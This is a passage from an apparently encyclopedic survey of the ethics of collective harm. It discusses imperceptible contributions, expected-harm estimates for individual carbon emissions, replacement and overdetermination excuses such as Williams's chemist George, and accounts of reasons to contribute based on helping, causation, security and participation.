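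One of Parfit's explanations is that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, so each torturer adds a little to the pain of a thousand people. The other appeals to what the torturers do together, which is a different kind of ground for a duty. Kagan finds unnoticeable increases in pain hard to believe, since what is bad about pain is how it feels. He argues instead that the case is impossible. He imagines a single victim and a thousand switches, and considers how the victim would answer "are you in pain?" at each setting.

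1. With no switches on, the victim answers no.
2. If one more switch never made a difference to how the victim felt, the answer at each setting would be the same as at the setting before.
3. The victim would then still answer no with all thousand switches on.
4. But at that point the victim is in agony and answers yes.
5. So at least one switch makes a difference that the victim feels.

The change may be very slight, such as the first moment of hesitation or a rise from ten to eleven reports of mild discomfort in a hundred. The victim might also be unable to tell two neighbouring settings apart directly, yet notice that setting 67 feels different from no current while setting 66 does not. If Kagan is right, the torturers are in the same position as the shoppers, since each torturer has some chance of throwing a switch that hurts the victim.

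Julia Nefsky replies that Kagan gives too little attention to an ancient puzzle, the sorites paradox. Enough grains of sand make a heap, but no single grain seems to turn a few grains into one. The boundary of being in pain may be similarly blurred, so that no particular switch takes the victim across it. The victim's answer must change at some point, but the switch thrown at that moment need not be the cause. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), another of Chappell's essays, quotes Nefsky's comparison. Someone raises a voltage one nanovolt (a billionth of a volt) at a time on a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. Once the voltage is close to a kilovolt, the display may change at any moment, and any change is probably caused by some mechanical or environmental disturbance. Nefsky infers that we cannot say the display would have stayed the same without the last nanovolt.

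Chappell accepts that the last nanovolt may be irrelevant. But given the exact disturbance at that moment, the display would have changed at some minimum voltage, and one of the nanovolts, perhaps an earlier one, raised the voltage to that level. A threshold that moves unpredictably is still a threshold, and an actor can still have a chance of crossing it. Chappell later calls the mistake of overlooking this the fluctuation fallacy. His reply seems to me decisive against the meter example.

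Chappell has more trouble with vagueness itself. His general answer is that only our words are vague, while the things that matter come in degrees. For example, it may be unclear when a fish stock stops being "healthy", but each fish taken, or every few fish, makes the stock a little less able to recover. One reader objected that fairness may be different. If two people have an equal claim to millions of gallons of water, it hardly seems unfair for one of them to get an extra drop. What matters may be rough equality, which has no precise boundary. Chappell conceded that this was a more compelling case, though he suggested that each extra drop might make the division very slightly less fair.

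Hedden argues, without relying on the victim's reports, that at least one switch must make the pain worse, whether or not the victim can tell. If one state is exactly as painful as a second, and the second exactly as painful as a third, then the first is exactly as painful as the third. A series of equally painful states could therefore never lead from no pain to agony. If the amount of pain each switch adds can be expressed as a number, these amounts add up to the total pain. A torturer who is equally likely to be at any point in the sequence then does a thousandth of the total harm on average, like the actor with no information in the worked example.

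This keeps the conclusion by giving up one of Kagan's assumptions. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) argues that the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every case of collective harm, but don't imply that anyone can perceive it. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing such a threshold need not do any morally relevant harm. So either pain can get worse unnoticed, or some torturers' acts may have no chance of making things worse. The first seems easier to accept. Someone who is bad at comparing their own sensations may not realise they are in more pain than a minute ago, but the extra pain would still be bad for them.

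Hedden finds exceptions. Two outcomes may be *on a par*, meaning neither is better but they are not exactly equal. In a long series of outcomes, the last could then be much worse than the first even though none is worse than the one before it. He argues that a plausible theory of choice would still rule out contributing in such cases. He also imagines infinitely many people who all go to hell if infinitely many of them flip a switch. The chance that any one flip is pivotal is zero in this case, because a single flip can't turn a finite number into an infinite one.

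Nefsky's objection about tiny differences uses a version of the torture with only one victim. Each of a thousand torturers gets a back massage for taking part, while the expected harm of each button is a fifth of a barely perceptible increase in pain. If the massage is worth more than that, the calculation seems to permit them all to press. Chappell points out that even a tiny increase in pain may outweigh a massage if it lasts long enough. More importantly, if each massage outweighs the pain from its own button, the thousand massages together outweigh the victim's whole agony. The same problem would arise if one person pressed every button to get massages for a thousand others, so the objection is to adding up many small pleasures and setting them against one person's suffering. The objection is serious, but someone can reject that way of weighing and still accept that each button does a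 small expected harm.

### Putting numbers on one person's emissions

Researchers have worked hardest to estimate the expected difference one person makes in the case of climate change. John Nolt (2011) concluded that an average American's lifetime emissions cause the suffering or death of one or two future people. According to Kawall's *Future Harms and Current Offspring* (2011), Nolt put the average American's share of total emissions at about one two-billionth and assumed that climate change would seriously harm two billion people over the next thousand years. Gesang, in *Utilitarianism and Heruristics*, objects that multiplying a share of emissions by the total harm is not an expected-utility analysis, since it leaves out the probability that any given emission has an effect. Nolt's figure is also an average, which, as Budolfson argued, need not equal the expected difference.

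Later estimates often give the expected effect of an additional tonne of carbon dioxide. Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, added emissions to a model of the climate and the economy and counted the extra deaths from changes in temperature up to 2100. By this estimate, about 4,434 tonnes emitted in 2020 cause one expected death. At 2017 emissions per person, an average American emits 1,276 tonnes over a full life expectancy, enough to cause 0.29 expected deaths. The uncertainty is large, since the range per tonne in Bressler's abstract works out at between −0.22 and 0.87 deaths per American lifetime. A negative figure would mean that warming prevented more temperature-related deaths than it caused.

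*The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming* (2019) makes a cruder estimate. It assumes that burning a trillion tonnes of carbon will kill a billion people, which works out to one death per 1,000 tonnes of carbon, or 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. This is close to Bressler's figure, but the two studies count different deaths over different periods, so the agreement is weak evidence for either. One person's expected harm also depends heavily on what everyone else does. In *How much harm does each of us do?*, John Broome tentatively estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world does very little about climate change, and by about half a year if it responds moderately strongly.

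The most recent estimate, from Burke, Zahid and Diffenbaugh (2026), is that a person who took one long-haul flight a year for a decade caused about $25,000 of future damage by 2100, with a range from $6,000 to $77,000. That is roughly $2,500 per flight. An earlier version of the study, *Quantifying Climate Change Loss and Damage Consistent with a Social Cost* (2023), put the damage from the same flights at about $5,500. According to Stanford's *Study links past emissions to trillions in future economic damages*, the estimates rose because the researchers now include longer-lasting effects of hot years on economic output. The result also depends on the discount rate for future losses, which the researchers set at 2% a year.

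Whether such figures apply to a single flight or drive depends on how emissions cause harm. Broome (2024), in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, holds that harm is roughly proportional to cumulative emissions. If so, each tonne does about the average harm, and there is little reason to dispute applying the figures to a single trip. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, considers the alternative, that harm occurs when emissions cross certain thresholds. Budolfson has argued that a single drive would then have essentially no chance of doing harm, because without it the rest of the world would have crossed the same threshold a fraction of a second later. Broome replies that the atmosphere is so chaotic that even this delay could change where a storm strikes. Nefsky answers, convincingly, that the delay is as likely to reduce the storm's harm as to increase it.

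She thinks a better reply is that emissions may one day peak. If they peak just as the world reaches a threshold, every drive up to that point made a difference. She thinks this coincidence highly unlikely and suspects that the expected harm may be too small to outweigh the pleasure of a drive. But the small chance does not settle the matter, because the harm is correspondingly large. Nobody can tell where the peak will fall between two thresholds, so if they lie a billion tonnes apart, one extra tonne has about a one in a billion chance of carrying the peak past a threshold. Passing it does a billion times the average harm per tonne. The expected harm of the extra tonne is therefore about equal to the average, as it was with the butcher's crates.

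Nefsky argues that even if the numbers are right, they do not give a believable account of anyone's duties. She contrasts two people. Ms Lavish heats an indoor pool, flies away for weekends and takes her SUV out on Sundays for fun. Ms Green lives in a tiny flat without air conditioning, almost always walks, cycles or takes public transport, and occasionally drives an old Toyota to the woods to hike. Suppose a drive by either woman emits 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide and gives her the same pleasure. On Bressler's central estimate, each drive causes about one 440,000th of a death. If that makes Lavish's drive wrong, it makes Green's wrong too. *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* likewise objects that Broome's argument for expected harm "overgenerates".

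A defender of the calculation can accept the verdict on Green. If a flight to Italy does $2,500 of damage to other people, it is not absurd to ask her whether the holiday is worth that much. But the calculation cannot explain why Green, who has already given up so much, seems more entitled to her drive than Lavish is to hers. It is applied to each act separately, so two acts with the same harms and benefits get the same answer whoever performs them. Nefsky concludes that the duty must be imperfect, which means it requires people to do something substantial about the harm but leaves them some choice about which acts to give up.

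## When someone else would take the risk anyway

An actor can hold back completely and still prevent nothing if someone else steps in. If a chemist turns down a post in weapons research and the laboratory hires the next applicant, the work goes on without him. This is a case of *pre-emption*, in which another actor would have caused the harm if this one had not. The expected-difference calculation gives the chemist no reason to refuse, because it compares the outcomes of taking and refusing the post, and here they are the same.

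Jonathan Glover discussed this excuse in his 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". His example is a scientist who agrees that his country would do better not to develop chemical weapons, but points out, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Defenders of British arms sales to South Africa argued similarly. Glover worries that the excuse seems to justify almost anything, since someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber at Belsen.

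Glover separates this excuse from the claim that one's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they have scruples, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go just as hungry, although no bandit has taken enough from anyone to notice. Glover concludes that, by what he calls the principle of divisibility, an unnoticeable contribution counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm rather than as zero. One bandit's staying at home would leave the villagers with a hundred more beans. But the principle doesn't help with the scientist, because the laboratory would be just as busy without that scientist.

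Venkatesh concludes that pre-emption is a real inefficacy problem even if every tiny effect counts. The research advances if anyone takes the laboratory post, so filling it crosses a threshold. But someone was already certain to take the post, so one chemist's acceptance doesn't make that more likely.

### What George's case is meant to show

George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's story, has just finished his doctorate. His health is poor, he can't find work, and the strain is hurting his wife and small children. An older chemist can get him a job in chemical-warfare research. George opposes such weapons, but the older man tells him that if he refuses, a contemporary without scruples will take the job and probably pursue the research with more zeal. In *Against Utilitarianism*, Williams points out that a utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on everyone's well-being, will think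 it obvious that George should accept.

Williams used the story to criticize the way utilitarians reach their answers. According to Venkatesh (2024), in *Williams’s Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem*, he denied that it was meant to prove utilitarianism false by showing that it gives George the wrong advice, though readers often take it that way. In a companion case, a captain will shoot twenty prisoners unless a visitor, Jim, shoots one of them, and Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right about what Jim should do. He held that people have a special responsibility for their own acts that they don't have for anyone else's. If George refuses, the research that follows belongs to the other chemist's projects, not his. A utilitarian calculation ignores this and treats the rival's research as one of two results George can choose between. For Williams, then, the certainty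 that someone else would do the research doesn't by itself settle what George should do, a thought that also underlies the idea of complicity.

Glover looks for consequentialist reasons to refuse. A scientist who turns down the job may find more useful research to do, which a rival without scruples probably wouldn't have looked for. His refusal may also make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Williams doubts that such effects would change the answer in George's case, because few people would hear of his decision and those who did would probably have made up their minds already. George might feel terrible in the job, but if that is only because he thinks he has done wrong, a utilitarian who thinks he has done right can't consistently give the feeling much weight. Glover admits that side effects won't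 always favour refusal, since an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting.

### Partial replacement

When one actor gives up a harmful activity, others often take up only part of it. If they take up a fraction *r*, restraint achieves 1 − *r* of its apparent effect. For example, if a company leaves coal in the ground that would have emitted 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and rivals replace 70% of it, *r* is 0.7 and total emissions fall by 30,000 tonnes. On Bressler's central estimate of one expected death per 4,434 tonnes, the company prevents about 7 deaths, rather than the 23 or so it would prevent if rivals replaced none of the coal.

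In an ordinary market, *r* usually lies between 0 and 1. The company's withdrawal raises the price, which leads rivals to expand but also puts off some buyers. Venkatesh describes two mechanisms that could push *r* up to 1 for personal emissions. One is that people eventually burn all the fossil fuel there is, so whatever one person leaves, another burns. The other is a cap-and-trade scheme, under which firms need permits to emit and the number of permits is fixed. If a passenger gives up flying, the airline needs fewer permits, and other firms buy and use the ones it leaves.

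Venkatesh doesn't think either mechanism is complete, since some fuel may stay in the ground and many emissions need no permit. But cutting one's emissions by a tonne probably lowers the total by less than a tonne, so estimates that ignore replacement, such as Broome's figure of $1 of expected harm for a drive in an SUV, are too high. Under a fixed cap, giving up a flight may remove nothing, while buying a permit and retiring it, as some environmentalists do, removes a full tonne.

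The replacement may also be more harmful than the original. If each unit of the rivals' activity does *k* times as much harm, the actual effect of restraint is 1 − *kr* times its apparent effect. The table shows how many tonnes of carbon dioxide the coal company prevents if its rivals' coal is as clean as its own, and if their coal emits 50% more.

| Share that rivals replace | Equally clean coal (*k* = 1) | Dirtier coal (*k* = 1.5) |
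|---|---|---|
| **None** | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| **50%** | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| **70%** | 30,000 | −5,000 |
| **100%** | 0 | −50,000 |

Restraint makes matters worse once *k* exceeds 1/*r*. With 70% replacement, this happens if the rivals' coal is more than about 43% dirtier.

The same formula works when replacement is uncertain, with *r* as the probability that someone steps in. Suppose George thinks the keen rival has an 80% chance of taking the job if he refuses, and would advance the research 50% further than George would. The expected research if George refuses is 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2 times what he would have done, so refusing makes things worse on average. If the rival is only 10% more productive, the figure is 0.88, and refusing prevents an average of 12% of the research George would have done. So George's excuse can hold even when replacement is uncertain, but it then depends on how much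 more research the rival would do.

### When more than enough people already cause the harm

In *overdetermination*, more people act than the harm requires, so it happens even if one of them holds back and nobody takes their place. In *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, Barry and Øverland imagine Robinson, who lives on a small island in a lake. Fifty-one people shovel waste from their gardens into the lake, and the rising water drowns him. Forty loads would have been enough. Tom, one of the fifty-one, knows all of this before he starts.

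If Tom holds back, fifty loads still go into the lake. Twelve of the fifty-one people already involved would have to hold back to save Robinson. To keep the weapons post empty, by contrast, every suitable chemist who would accept it must refuse, including people who have so far done nothing and may not know that the job exists.

Kagan's reasoning about small chances doesn't give Tom a duty, because Tom knows he won't be pivotal. A sceptic will say that he therefore has no reason to hold back. Barry and Øverland think this position is powerful and don't claim to refute it, but they point out an awkward consequence. If a rescuer could save Robinson in a way that burdened the shovellers, it would seem fair to impose a greater burden on Tom than on a bystander, which is hard to explain if Tom had no reason to hold back.

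Barry and Øverland's own proposal starts from how Robinson dies. If people tip in their loads one after another, the first forty flood the island and the other eleven contribute nothing. If everyone tips at once from the same distance, 40/51 of each load, or about 78%, contributes to the flood. Before acting, Tom doesn't know whether his load will be among those that flood the island. They hold that his reason to refrain depends on how bad the outcome is and on the probability that he will be among its actual causes. If he doesn't know his place in the order, that probability is 40/51.

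This reason is weaker than the reason not to cause a death that would not otherwise happen. Tom could shovel waste into the lake in this case if that were the only way to save a drowning stranger, but not if his load made the difference between life and death for Robinson. Even in this case, he shouldn't do it just to help a friend tidy her garden. If he has to dump waste to dig up precious stones, he can't keep all the profit.

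*Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) objects that this proposal relies too much on causation. Suppose 67 people buy chickens from Kagan's butcher, who orders another crate after every 25 sales, and each buyer knows their place in the queue. The last 17 know that they won't be among the causes of any order, so the proposal gives them no reason not to buy, although many people would think they had one. The proposal also doesn't explain why being one of the causes of a death is wrong if the victim is no worse off. Robinson may die a few minutes sooner because of Tom, which matters, but one person's drive may change the harm from climate change by far less.

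The objection that Robinson is no worse off seems more serious. Barry and Øverland can accept that the last 17 buyers do nothing wrong in this respect, but they still need to say what is bad about being a cause when the outcome is fixed. The probability they use also falls as more people join in, to 10% with 400 shovellers, so Tom's reason to hold back gets weaker. George's case is different because, if he takes the job, he is certain to be among the causes of whatever weapons his research produces. Their account therefore gives him a fairly strong reason to refuse, though a weaker one than if no rival were waiting.

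### How much anyone knows about the replacement

In Williams's story, the older chemist tells George what will happen if he refuses, but real actors have to find this out themselves. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours had promoted replaceability as a way to think about jobs, but in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) it warned that confident claims about replaceability need much more detailed analysis. It suggests asking the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you, and notes that someone who suits a job especially well is probably hard to replace.

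Comparing oneself with a single rival is also too simple. Todd (2012) points out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that one replacement leads to another. If the rival chemist leaves a pesticide firm to join the weapons laboratory, the firm has to hire someone too, and that person may leave a third job. George will also do something else with his time. The full effect of his refusal is the sum of all these changes, and he can seldom trace more than the first.

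Ordinary hiring gives some reason to think that a replacement would not fully make up for the person who refuses. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, considers a charity doctor, Sophie, who saves ten lives a week. If she turned down the post, the charity would hire its second choice, who might save nine, so Sophie's real contribution is one life a week. Similarly, if a laboratory chooses its weapons researchers well, its second choice will usually be slightly less productive than its first, so the first choice slows the research by refusing. George's refusal would speed up the research only because the laboratory's alternative is keener than he is.

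### An excuse that suits the person who uses it

People who gain from a harmful activity have a motive to believe that others would continue it without them. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, mention that Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016 both defended British arms sales by saying that other suppliers would step in. Some AI developers now make a similar argument, saying that rivals would overtake them if they paused.

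Ziegler and colleagues tested the excuse in an experimental market where each trade earned the traders money but cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. Each person could trade one unit in one version and up to three in another, so a trader who held back could still reduce the total. In a third version, any one trader could serve the whole market, so nobody's restraint made a difference. In that version, 83% of participants tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm, compared with 16% in the single-unit market and 32% in the three-unit market. Participants still judged trading about equally inappropriate in all three versions.

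Those who traded weren't necessarily deceiving themselves, since the experimenters had made replacement easy. But the judgements suggest that many acted on an excuse they did not think justified their conduct. In a further test, Ziegler and colleagues led some traders to believe that more of the others were active, and those traders became more active too.

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, found signs that a clear social norm against a selfish act may weaken the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. They stated the result more strongly in a 2017 version of the paper, reporting that participants did not use the excuse where a norm condemned the act. Where there was no norm, participants were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else might do so anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the vaccine experiment, where most people made trades that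 violated a norm they themselves reported. A norm may restrain people more when they face an occasional rival than when they are in a market where anyone can replace them.

### When every actor gives the same excuse

Suppose a laboratory offers a job to two applicants in turn, George and then Anna, both of whom would prefer that nobody did the research. George would accept only because he expects Anna to accept if he doesn't. But if he refuses, Anna is the last applicant, so she can't use the excuse that someone else would do the research anyway. If she is as conscientious as George, she will also refuse, and he was wrong to think he would be replaced. The same holds for any longer queue of applicants who know one another's motives. The excuse is true only if someone later in the queue is willing to do the harm without it.

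Actors who choose at the same time can get stuck more easily. Two firms may each launch a dangerous product only because they expect the other to, and each launch confirms the other's expectation. Like the dyke owners in the assurance game, both would have held back if they had trusted each other. Each firm's excuse that the other would launch anyway is true, but together they could have avoided the harm.

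Glover doubts that it helps to answer such excuses with the common question "What if everyone did the same?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that the answer depends on how one describes the act. It would be terrible if all scientists worked on chemical weapons. But if the act is "taking the job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it", then nothing would be worse if everyone did it. One could insist on leaving other people's conduct out of the description, but then following the test can be dangerous. A state that disarms because universal disarmament would be good may be destroyed if no other state does.

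### Where the excuse is correct

Some consequentialists accept that the replacement argument is sometimes right. MacAskill applies it to a petrochemical engineer who intends to give much of her salary to charity. If another engineer would take the post and cause the same emissions, she makes nobody worse off by taking it, and her donations may do a lot of good. He does not extend this to work such as contract killing or guarding a concentration camp. He argues that a morally sensitive person could hardly bring themselves to do such work, and that there are also strong objections to it that don't depend on consequences.

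Glover reaches a similar conclusion about the scientist. He thinks that unless the alternatives or side effects change the verdict, we should accept that taking the job makes no difference and is not wrong. He rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objects that someone who refuses to take part, when refusing makes the outcome worse, leaves other people to suffer the consequences. We may admire the character of a person who can't bring himself to do a terrible thing and still think he made the wrong decision.

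But if George takes the job because he will advance the research less than his rival would, he has to go on advancing it less. Glover imagines a scientist who works as slowly as he can without being dismissed, and warns that someone who deceives his employer every day may find it hard to keep dishonesty out of the rest of his life. If George instead becomes absorbed in the problems and does the work well, the excuse no longer applies.

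Glover also thought that people should sometimes keep quiet about cases in which the excuse is sound. He put this conclusion at the end of his paper, imitating the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who had buried a similar remark about secrecy on page 490 of *The Methods of Ethics*.

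## Reasons to contribute that do not depend on changing the outcome

Tom's load of waste does not determine whether Robinson drowns, and George's refusal would not stop the weapons research. Many people still feel that both men have some reason not to take part. They may also feel that a villager has some reason to carry a sandbag to a threatened dyke, even if one bag will not determine whether it holds. Philosophers who share this feeling disagree about where the reason comes from, particularly whether it has anything to do with affecting the outcome.

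### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky argues in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if it makes no difference to it. She believes that ordinary voters already think this way. Writing in *Featured Philosop-her* before the 2016 American presidential election, Nefsky (2016) predicted that many people would vote for Hillary Clinton because they thought their vote did something towards her winning, without imagining that she might win by one vote.

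An act can be one of the causes of an outcome without helping to bring it about. In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo recounts Nefsky's example of a driver whose parking meter already has enough money to last until six o'clock, when parking becomes free. She adds more coins anyway, and the police see a time later than six on the meter and leave her alone. Nefsky counts the extra coins among the causes of her avoiding a fine, but they were useless because she was never at risk of being fined for having too little money in the meter.

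On Nefsky's account, an act of a certain type could help to bring about an outcome if three conditions hold when the actor acts:

1. The act could be part of what causes the outcome.
2. The outcome may come about, at least partly because enough people perform acts of this type.
3. The outcome may fail to come about, at least partly because too few people do.

The actor has a reason to contribute because the act could help, even though whether it does help depends on what happens next. If a dyke collapses, for example, nobody has helped to save it.

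Suppose that the sea is rising against a dyke and a thousand villagers can each bring a sandbag. Enough villagers may come to save the dyke, or too few. Each bag could therefore help, so each villager has a reason to bring one, even if no single bag would determine whether the village floods. If the foundations have already given way, no number of bags can save the dyke, and bringing one is useless. A villager who doesn't know about the foundations still has what Nefsky calls a subjective reason to bring a bag, because as far as she knows it could help.

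A sandbag is equally useless if the dyke is certain to hold. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, imagines passengers bailing out a sinking ship with buckets, while pumps that never fail are set to start just before it is too late. The pumps would save the ship without any bailing, so no bucketful helps, even if the passengers bail fast enough that each bucketful may be part of what keeps the ship afloat.

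The account's implications are less clear when the villagers could save the dyke but one of them is certain that nobody else will come. In her 2023 paper, Nefsky finds it implausible that anyone has a reason to pour a pint into the water cart while knowing that no one else will. On this view, if the villager is certain that her neighbours won't come, her bag is as useless as it would be if the dyke's foundations were broken. But the neighbours could still choose to come. Gunnemyr and Touborg, in *Reasons for action*, treat every combination of people's choices as a relevant possibility, and cite Nefsky's 2017 paper in support. If that is the right sense of "possible", the villager still has a reason to bring her bag, though probably a weak one, because Nefsky suggests that such reasons weaken as the outcome gets closer to being settled.

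Asker objects that, with this suggestion, the account fails by standards that Nefsky applied to others. Nefsky complained that a small expected difference may be too weak a reason to outweigh a minor pleasure or convenience. But helping is also a matter of chance. Shoppers might close factory farms by refusing to buy chicken, but a new law might close them instead, and producers who lose customers might find new markets. A shopper's reason to refuse then rests on a small chance of making a small contribution.

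A defender could reply that the act makes progress whatever the odds, since each pint brings the thirsty men one drop closer to relief. Asker answers that supporters of the expected-difference view can say something similar, because an act that might be pivotal makes a good result a little more likely. This seems right, since it is hard to see why poor odds would weaken one of these reasons but not the other. Asker acknowledges, however, that Nefsky's account has the advantage of applying even to cases without thresholds, if there are any.

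Asker's other main objection concerns what counts as an act of the relevant type. "Pouring in a pint" excludes a donor who gives nine-tenths of a pint. "Adding water" includes one who gives a single drop, and if all ten thousand donors gave a drop, the men would have one pint between them. Nefsky had demanded a reason to do specifically the kind of thing that would relieve the men if enough people did it. The obvious reply is that the reason gets stronger as the gift gets larger. Asker thinks this comes close to meeting the demand as stated but doesn't fully meet it. Nefsky later accepts that a theory may include a reason to add a mere molecule of water, as long as the reason to add a pint is substantially stronger, and the reply succeeds by that standard.

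Fanciullo imagines replacing the other donors with 9,999 machines, each as likely to release a pint into the cart as the person it replaced. Nefsky's conditions refer to acts, and machines don't act, so the account seems to give the one human donor no reason to contribute, even though that donor's pint would do exactly what it did before. If the conditions instead covered any addition of water, they would also hold when a single machine will release either 9,999 pints or none, and in that case one more pint looks pointless. Fanciullo speculates that a donor's reason may depend on the others being willing to contribute if enough people do. If so, a villager whose neighbours aren't willing to help even if enough others do has no reason to go to the dyke alone.

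### Being one of the causes

Another view is that being one of the causes of an outcome matters morally. This view needs a test for causes that works when more people act than necessary. *Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) gives the example of three walkers who find a jogger trapped under a tree trunk. Two people could lift it, but all three do. Under a common legal test, an act is a cause only if the result would not have happened without it. The jogger would still have been rescued if any one of the walkers had not helped, so by this test none of them contributed.

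Braham and van Hees prefer a test that has become more accepted in legal theory. An act counts as a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, meaning a set of actual events that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that act. The actions of any two walkers form such a set, so all three contributed to the rescue.

The same test applies to elections. Suppose 100 people vote, a candidate needs 51 votes, and Jones gets 60. She would still have won with one vote fewer. But each vote for her is enough for victory when combined with 50 of the others, and those 50 are not enough without it. All 60 votes are therefore causes of her victory. According to *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that voters are morally responsible for results they cause in this way. They earn credit by voting for good parties,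 which gives them a reason to do so even when the result is not close.

Braham and van Hees also use the test to measure how much each actor contributed, by counting the sufficient sets in which that actor is necessary. Suppose three units of waste will poison a river. Firm A dumps two units, and firms B and C dump one each. Three sets of firms are sufficient: A with B, A with C, and all three together. A is necessary in every set, B only in the first, and C only in the second. Braham and van Hees prefer a measure that generalises an index of voting power. It gives A three-fifths of the causal contribution and the others a fifth each, although A dumped only half of the waste. Large actors may thus bear a more than proportionate share of responsibility.

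*Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* accepts that surplus votes are causes but doubts that this matters morally. The example of the passengers with buckets gives this doubt some support. If they bail fast enough, their bailing is one of the causes of the rescue, but the pumps would have saved the same people without it.

Being a cause of an outcome seems to matter more when the outcome is bad. In Nefsky's example, someone fires at a victim at the same moment as another gunman whose shot is certain to kill. Even if the first person's bullet adds no pain, they seem to have a reason not to fire it.

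On the causal view, this difference determines whether an actor has a reason to hold back when certain that others will not. Gunnemyr and Touborg describe three boat owners on a lake who can each use a cheap toxic paint or a more expensive harmless one. The lake's ecosystem will collapse if two or more of them use the toxic paint. If two owners, Vanessa and Walter, are certain to use it, the lake will not survive, so the third owner's harmless paint can't be a cause of its survival. An account on which people should cause good outcomes therefore gives this owner no reason to pay more. But if the third owner also uses toxic paint, that paint and Vanessa's are together enough to destroy the lake, so the third owner's paint is one of the causes of the collapse. An account on which people should avoid being among the causes of harm, such as Barry and Øverland's, therefore gives this owner a reason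 to use the harmless paint.

### Making an outcome more secure

Gunnemyr and Touborg think the third owner also has a reason based on the lake's survival. They rely on the principle that when a group gets a worse outcome than it could have achieved, at least one member must have failed to act on a reason. If all three owners use toxic paint and the lake dies, at least one of them had a reason not to use it, and since they were all in the same position, they all had such a reason. Anyone who accepts the inefficacy argument will reject that principle.

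Gunnemyr and Touborg base their own account of the reason on *security*. An outcome that happens is more secure the more things would have to change for it not to happen. An outcome that doesn't happen is closer to happening the fewer things would have to change for it to happen. In their examples, the relevant changes are in what people do. If all three owners use toxic paint, two of them would have to switch to save the lake. If one uses harmless paint, the lake still dies, but it is closer to surviving because only one more owner would have to switch. They propose that someone has a reason to do whatever makes a better outcome more secure and a worse one less secure.

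The idea is most natural for backups. Two engineers notice a fault in a nuclear reactor, and each presses a button that is enough on its own to shut it down safely. Neither makes a difference to whether the reactor shuts down. But because both pressed, a disaster would have required two omissions, whereas one would have been enough if only one of them had pressed.

The account also applies to the water cart case, without assuming that anyone can feel an extra drop. Suppose 6,000 people have each given a pint and full relief takes 9,000 pints. One more donor reduces the shortfall from 3,000 pints to 2,999. "Full relief" has no exact boundary, but for any reasonable figure above the present total, another pint brings the men closer to it.

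Gunnemyr and Touborg claim that their security account also avoids a mistake in Nefsky's. Two game show contestants on opposite sides of a wall each win a million dollars if both raise their hands or if neither does. Sally raises hers, so the other contestant clearly has no reason to keep his hand down. But Nefsky's account seems to give him one, because Sally might have kept her hand down, and then keeping his down would have helped them both win. The security account starts from what Sally actually does, and since her hand is up, he makes their prize more secure only by raising his.

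The account starts from other people's actual conduct but treats that conduct as something they could change. If one instead treats Vanessa and Walter's use of toxic paint as fixed, the lake can't survive, and the third owner's choice has no effect on its security. Gunnemyr and Touborg suggest that people waver over such cases because they switch between these two views. Gunnemyr and Touborg choose to treat everyone's conduct as changeable, since otherwise they could not say that anyone had failed to act on a reason when the lake died.

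An actor who is certain that the others will not hold back therefore still has a reason to do so, but it is unclear how strong that reason is. The security account counts how many people would have to change, and it counts a wavering neighbour the same as one who will never give in. Budolfson's *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology* describes an enormous stampede that will keep killing people unless everyone stops. Anyone who stops alone will almost certainly be hurt or killed without helping anybody. Stopping alone still brings the crowd one person closer to a standstill, so the security account seems to imply that there is a reason to do it, though clearly nobody should.

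Gunnemyr and Touborg could answer that the runner's own safety outweighs this reason. But they would then need to say how much a step towards an outcome counts when the outcome will almost certainly not happen. If the step counts for less as the outcome becomes less likely, their account moves back towards weighing an act by the expected difference it makes.

### Taking part

Some philosophers think the reason to contribute comes from taking part in a collective action. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that someone takes part by intending to do their part in a joint project. That person shares authorship of the result, even if the others would have succeeded without them.

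Nefsky objects that appealing to "doing one's part" assumes what it is supposed to explain. Suppose a donor asks why she should give her pint of water if it won't help the thirsty men. We can answer that she would be doing her part in helping them only if giving the pint is a way of helping. If she can do her part just by expressing concern, she could hold up a supportive banner and keep her water.

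Wieland and van Oeveren (2020) tried to avoid this problem by leaving intentions out. On their view, as Nefsky describes it, people take part in causing an outcome if they add to a quantity that causes it once enough others have added too. The water in the cart and the greenhouse gas in the atmosphere are two such quantities. People have a reason to take part in groups that benefit others and a reason to stay out of groups that harm them.

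Nefsky tests this principle on a contribution that is obviously useless. Two starving hikers reach a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. One passer-by has a five-dollar bill and another has a ten, which together buy three bars. A third has only a quarter, which would raise the total to $15.25, still enough for only three bars. The quarter would add to the money that feeds the hikers, so the principle implies that the third passer-by has a moral reason to put it in, but there seems to be no such reason.

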